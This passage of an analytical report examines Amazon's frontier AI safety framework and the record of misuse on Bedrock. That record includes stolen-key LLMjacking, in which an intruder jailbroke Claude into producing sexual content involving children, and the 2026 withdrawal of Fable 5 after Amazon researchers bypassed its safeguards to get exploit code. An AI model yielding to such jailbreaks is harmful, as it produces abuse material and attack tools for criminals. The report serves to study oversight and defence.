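- give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
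- help a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation
- replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks

The first two are misuse thresholds, and they cover only help beyond what people can get from public research or existing tools such as internet search. Amazon made the same comparison for Titan in 2023, but it has since added a commitment not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold until it has put appropriate safeguards in place.

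The thresholds are high enough to leave out most everyday misuse. A model could write convincing phishing emails or help someone harass a former partner without coming near any of them.

Before release, Amazon tests the limits of what a model can do, using standard benchmarks, expert attackers and "uplift studies", which compare people who have the model with people who don't to see how much it helps. If the model crosses a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests again, and senior leaders decide whether to release it.

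Amazon's list of safeguards starts with three it described in 2023: screening training data, training models to behave safely, and moderating prompts and outputs. Amazon then adds resistance to customers' attempts to remove a model's safety training by training it further, and a process for responding to incidents such as new jailbreaks. It also says it will share threat patterns "where appropriate" through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, though it had not named any such body in 2023.

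Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, reported that the model scored 29% on a difficult test of virology troubleshooting, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22%. Answering such questions is different from guiding a novice through making a weapon. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the weapons threshold overall.

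The same study found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on related topics. This counts in the framework's favour because Amazon acted even though the model had not crossed the threshold.

The cyber evaluation was less clear. Krishna and colleagues define the threshold at one point as helping a "non-expert", but elsewhere they use the framework's wording, which refers to a moderately skilled person. A model would stay below the "non-expert" threshold more easily, because it has to do more of the work for a novice. The discrepancy probably made no difference for this model, which could often find a weakness but struggled to turn it into a working attack.

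Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. It doesn't seem to have published a revision by late 2026, though it could have reviewed the framework without revising it. The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation in January 2026 used the same three risk areas.

### How the framework scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, the same as the median. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

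| Area | Amazon | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 23% | 21% |
| Governance | 22% | 20% |

Amazon scores slightly better than its peers on safeguards and on who makes decisions, but worse on identifying what could go wrong. All the scores are low, partly because the standard is deliberately demanding. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would still score only 51%. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly.

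Stelling and colleagues mark companies down for language that leaves them free to decide later what to do, and Amazon's promise of "appropriate" safeguards has this problem. An outsider would struggle to show that Amazon had broken this promise. That could soon matter in court as well as in rankings, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

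The framework's biggest limitation for Bedrock is that it covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon", which leaves out Claude and every other outside model that AWS sells. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own frameworks, both of which scored higher than Amazon's, but Amazon does not promise to keep an outside model off Bedrock if it crosses one of Amazon's thresholds. Amazon could therefore hold back a Nova model as too dangerous and still sell access to an equally capable model from another company.

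## What misuse and enforcement are on record?

The best-documented misuse of Bedrock is by thieves who run AI models on other people's accounts. In the most detailed public case, from the summer of 2024, AWS blocked the account only after more than 75,000 requests had gone through. Much less is public about how AWS acts against its own customers. Amazon publishes yearly figures on child sexual abuse material, but its reports for 2024 and 2025 do not include the number of Bedrock customers it questioned, suspended or banned.

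### The Permiso experiment

Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for the use of stolen credentials to run large language models through someone else's cloud account, which leaves the owner with the bill. The security company Permiso first saw this happen to a client on Bedrock in February 2024, and then to several more. In almost every case, someone had exposed an access key, a long-lived credential that lets software log in to AWS, on the code-sharing site GitHub. None of the clients had turned on invocation logging, the Bedrock setting that records prompts and outputs, so Permiso could not tell what the thieves were using the models for.

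Permiso opened a test account with logging turned on and deliberately posted the account's key on GitHub. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes the sequence of events.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Permiso posted the key, and strangers tried to use it on Bedrock within minutes. AWS spotted the exposed key and warned Permiso by email. |
| 1 August | AWS spotted the key again and put it under quarantine, which limits what a key can do. The quarantine did not cover Bedrock. |
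| 5 August | One intruder's requests rose into the thousands. |
| 6 August | AWS restricted the account's use of Bedrock, which stopped the abuse. |
| 2 October | AWS added Bedrock to the quarantine. |

AWS intervened about 35 hours after the surge began and 42 days after the first malicious use. Over two days, the intruder had made more than 75,000 successful requests, nearly all from one internet address in Moldova. The requests appeared to come from a service that sold role-play chats with AI characters. Almost all the chats were sexual, and a small share involved the sexual abuse of children.

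The case involved Anthropic's models, so it provides no evidence about Titan. Claude would normally refuse to produce much of this material, but the intruder bypassed its refusals with common jailbreaks. Permiso never established who ran the service. It found circumstantial links to one role-play site, which denied involvement and said it ran its own models on its own infrastructure.

The experiment cost Permiso $3,500, mostly for the intruder's requests, according to Krebs on Security (2024). That is less than five cents a request, which explains why a stolen key appeals to someone selling chat subscriptions.

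AWS told Krebs on Security that its services were working as designed and that "no customers were put at risk". It said the researchers had ignored basic security practices and "opted not to take action" when AWS warned them. This is a reasonable defence of the 42 days, because a real customer who cancelled the key after the first email would have ended the episode in June.

It is a weaker defence of what happened in August. Permiso had copied a mistake its clients had made, and AWS had already quarantined the key when the surge began. The quarantine blocked actions such as creating new cloud resources, but still let the intruder use Claude. AWS closed that gap the day before Permiso published its findings.

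### When the customer is the victim

In 2023, Amazon described a procedure of questioning customers about misuse and suspending those who continue. This assumes that the customer is responsible. If a customer's key has been stolen, questioning the customer can still help, because they can cancel the key, and suspension stops the traffic. But the thief can then switch to another stolen key.

The factors AWS weighs before a suspension also fit these cases badly. AWS would be assessing the victim on two of them, cooperation and the customer's own safeguards against misuse. An owner who overlooks a warning email could look uncooperative while knowing nothing about the abuse.

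AWS said it did not store prompts, so nobody could have read these without Permiso's logging. AWS's classifiers could still have flagged the account repeatedly, but the company told Krebs on Security only that it had identified "suspected compromised activity", which sounds more like detecting a stolen key than detecting forbidden content. The case is therefore not good evidence that AWS's abuse detection noticed thousands of sexual requests, though it does not prove that the classifiers missed them.

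Logging also deters some thieves. Ian Ahl, Permiso's head of threat research, told Krebs on Security that some check for it and avoid accounts where it is on. But Bedrock leaves logging off by default, and owners of accounts without it will find it hardest to discover what happened.

The form that customers had to complete before using Anthropic's models did little to stop intruders. Permiso found that intruders filled it in themselves or relied on one the account's owner had already submitted. Permiso, not AWS, gave Anthropic the full logs of the August abuse.

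AWS's newer retention rules would help investigators if a thief used Claude Fable 5 or one of its successors, but not if the thief used the older Claude models that the intruder Permiso described had used.

### LLMjacking since 2024

Thieves have since used Amazon's own models too. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a break-in that the security company Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder found credentials that the victim had left in public storage and gained administrator access within eight minutes, apparently with the help of AI. After checking that invocation logging was off, the intruder ran nine models on Bedrock, including four versions of Claude and two Amazon models, Nova Premier and Titan Image Generator.

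This is direct evidence of unauthorised use of Titan, but it doesn't show how well Titan's safeguards worked, because Brucato and Clark do not report what the intruder asked the models to produce. The requests could have been anything from harmless tests to attempts to generate forbidden images.

Attempts continued in 2026. On 13 June, the security company Darktrace flagged an AWS user whose activity suddenly came from an address in Vietnam (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The account tried to list and run Bedrock models, but the calls failed. Another security company, Entro, leaked working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit to see who would pick them up. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a largely automated trade in which bots test the keys and then try to run AI models with them.

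Red Sky Alliance cites research estimating that stolen access could cost a victim over $46,000 a day for models of the Claude 2 generation, and over $100,000 for Claude 3 Opus. Permiso's actual bill was far smaller, at $3,500 over two days. All these companies sell or promote security services, so they have some interest in making the problem look large. They also choose which cases to publish, so those cases don't show how common LLMjacking is.

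AWS recognises the threat. Less than two weeks after Permiso's findings came out, it created an entry for "Bedrock LLM Abuse" in its catalogue of attack techniques. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* acknowledges that a thief can sell access to the models while the account holder is responsible for the charges. It recommends several tools to customers:

- CloudTrail, which records who called a model and when, with 90 days of history available in the console
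- GuardDuty, which looks for unusual behaviour, including signs of LLM abuse
- invocation logging, for customers who need the prompts and outputs themselves
- access policies that stop an account from using Bedrock, or particular models, when it has no need to

The last of these may be the most useful against the intruder of November 2025, who ran many models from different companies. Brucato and Clark point out that calls to a model nobody in the company uses are a warning sign. A company that uses only one model could block the rest in advance, although a thief with full control of its accounts might be able to lift the block.

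Detection after the fact is harder because, as Red Sky Alliance notes, a single model request made with a stolen but valid login looks the same to AWS as a legitimate one. A change in the account's behaviour, such as a sudden surge or an unfamiliar location, can reveal the theft. GuardDuty is meant to catch such changes, but they don't show whether the prompts are harmful.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

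On 12 June 2026, AWS announced that it was withdrawing two Anthropic models from Bedrock, three days after launching them. Claude Fable 5 was generally available to customers, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was limited to a small vetted group. The US Commerce Department ordered the withdrawal after a discovery by Amazon.

Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. An Amazon spokesperson said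 only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. It received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted a notice about four hours later, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves a copy. AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", and that other models were unaffected.

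A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had been given 90 minutes to pull Fable 5. AWS posted its notice after that deadline, but Bedrock may still have met it, since AWS could have cut access before posting.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed the next day that Fable 5 was working on Bedrock again. Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both models. It had described restoring Mythos 5 to a set of approved US organisations, with wider access still under discussion.

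The episode tested rapid withdrawal, which Amazon's 2023 answer on misuse does not cover. AWS can evidently withdraw a model from every Bedrock customer within hours, but it is unclear whether it would do so on its own initiative. If the reports about Jassy are right, Amazon was worried enough to warn the government on Thursday, yet AWS seems to have kept selling Fable 5 until Anthropic asked it to stop on Friday.

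AWS's withdrawal applied to every customer, including those who had followed every rule, so it was not a punishment for misuse. The one allegation of actual abuse comes from the news outlet Semafor, whose report Nolan relays. It said the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the same jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company. The report contains no claim that any such use went through Bedrock.

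Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and acted only after it refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its later tests, every other model, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those tests are sound, removing Fable 5 did little to keep that capability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, which makes the claim easier to check.

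Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, security chief Amy Herzog wrote that the company's AI Red Team had helped improve the safeguards. Amazon is also working with Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. The draft scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

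For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Herzog welcomed Anthropic's commitments on response times but made none for AWS.

### What the child-safety figures cover

Amazon's most detailed public figures on abuse cover its reports of CSAM to NCMEC, the US clearing house. These rose from 64,195 in 2024 to 1,120,171 in 2025. Of the 2025 reports, 1,098,047 came from Amazon's scans of public web data that it was preparing to train its own models on, not from customers' prompts, so the rise doesn't show that abuse on Amazon's services increased.

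In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said human reviewers had since found that 99.60% of the training-data reports were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671.

The correction contradicts part of a Stanford CIS commentary, which had relayed from a Bloomberg report that all of Amazon's roughly 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 were matches to known abuse images and that none involved AI-generated material. The claim about AI-generated material still stands, but most of the supposed matches were evidently false. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division and "contained no actionable information". In January 2026 an Amazon spokesperson was still saying that the company's safeguards could not provide as much detail as consumer-facing tools, according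 to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). By April, Amazon had given NCMEC web addresses, where it had them, for the confirmed material.

A high false-alarm rate is tolerable when it only causes Amazon to discard a harmless picture from billions of training items. It would be much more serious if it led AWS to report an innocent Bedrock customer. Amazon does not say whether Bedrock uses the same detection system, so the 99.60% figure cannot be applied to customers' images. The figure does show why it matters that AWS now allows staff to check what Bedrock's CSAM detector flags.

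The table separates the main sources in Amazon's 2024 and 2025 reports.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI training data | 30,744 items, combined with hosted models | 1,098,047 suspected; 4,376 confirmed |
| Amazon Photos | 30,778 images | 21,437 images |
| Hotline notifications that Amazon confirmed as CSAM | 391 | 595 |
| Bedrock customers' use | No separate figure | No separate figure |

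The 2024 training-data figure of 30,744 items covers both Amazon's scans of training sets and its efforts to "responsibly host models", so some of the items could have come from Bedrock customers. Amazon wrote in the same report that Bedrock rejects and reports known CSAM, but did not say how often this had happened.

Amazon counted 26,500 reports of confirmed CSAM in 2025, or 22,124 excluding the 4,376 from training data. If each image from Amazon Photos counts as one report, only 687 are left for everything else, including the hotline cases and anything from Bedrock. Confirmed reports about Bedrock customers would then number in the hundreds at most, though a low number could reflect either little abuse or weak detection.

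Amazon also wrote in its 2025 report that it was "not aware of any instances of our models generating CSAM". That statement covers Titan and Nova but not Claude or the other outside models on Bedrock, so it does not contradict Permiso's finding that Claude had produced role-play about child abuse.

### Suspensions, bans and appeals

These two CSAM reports, the letter to Grassley and AWS's catalogue entry on Bedrock abuse do not name any suspended Bedrock customer or say how many customers lost access, appealed or got their access back. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure on AI risks, focuses on the Nova models, so it is not an account of how AWS polices customers who use Claude or Llama.

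The closest figure to an enforcement rate covers AWS as a whole. In 2025, when child-safety hotlines notified Amazon of possible CSAM involving AWS customers, the customers resolved the issue "without additional intervention" 91% of the time, up from 87% in 2024. This fits Amazon's 2023 description of its process, in which AWS contacts the customer first. Amazon does not say what it did in the remaining 9% of cases, or whether any of them involved Bedrock.

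The same reports give a response time, which Amazon's 2023 answer on misuse did not. Amazon took an average of 1.22 days to act on a hotline report in 2025, down from 2.6 days in 2024. But these averages cover all of Amazon's services, and only abuse that a hotline has already found. Hotlines can find an illegal image on a public website far more easily than a private exchange between a Bedrock customer and a model.
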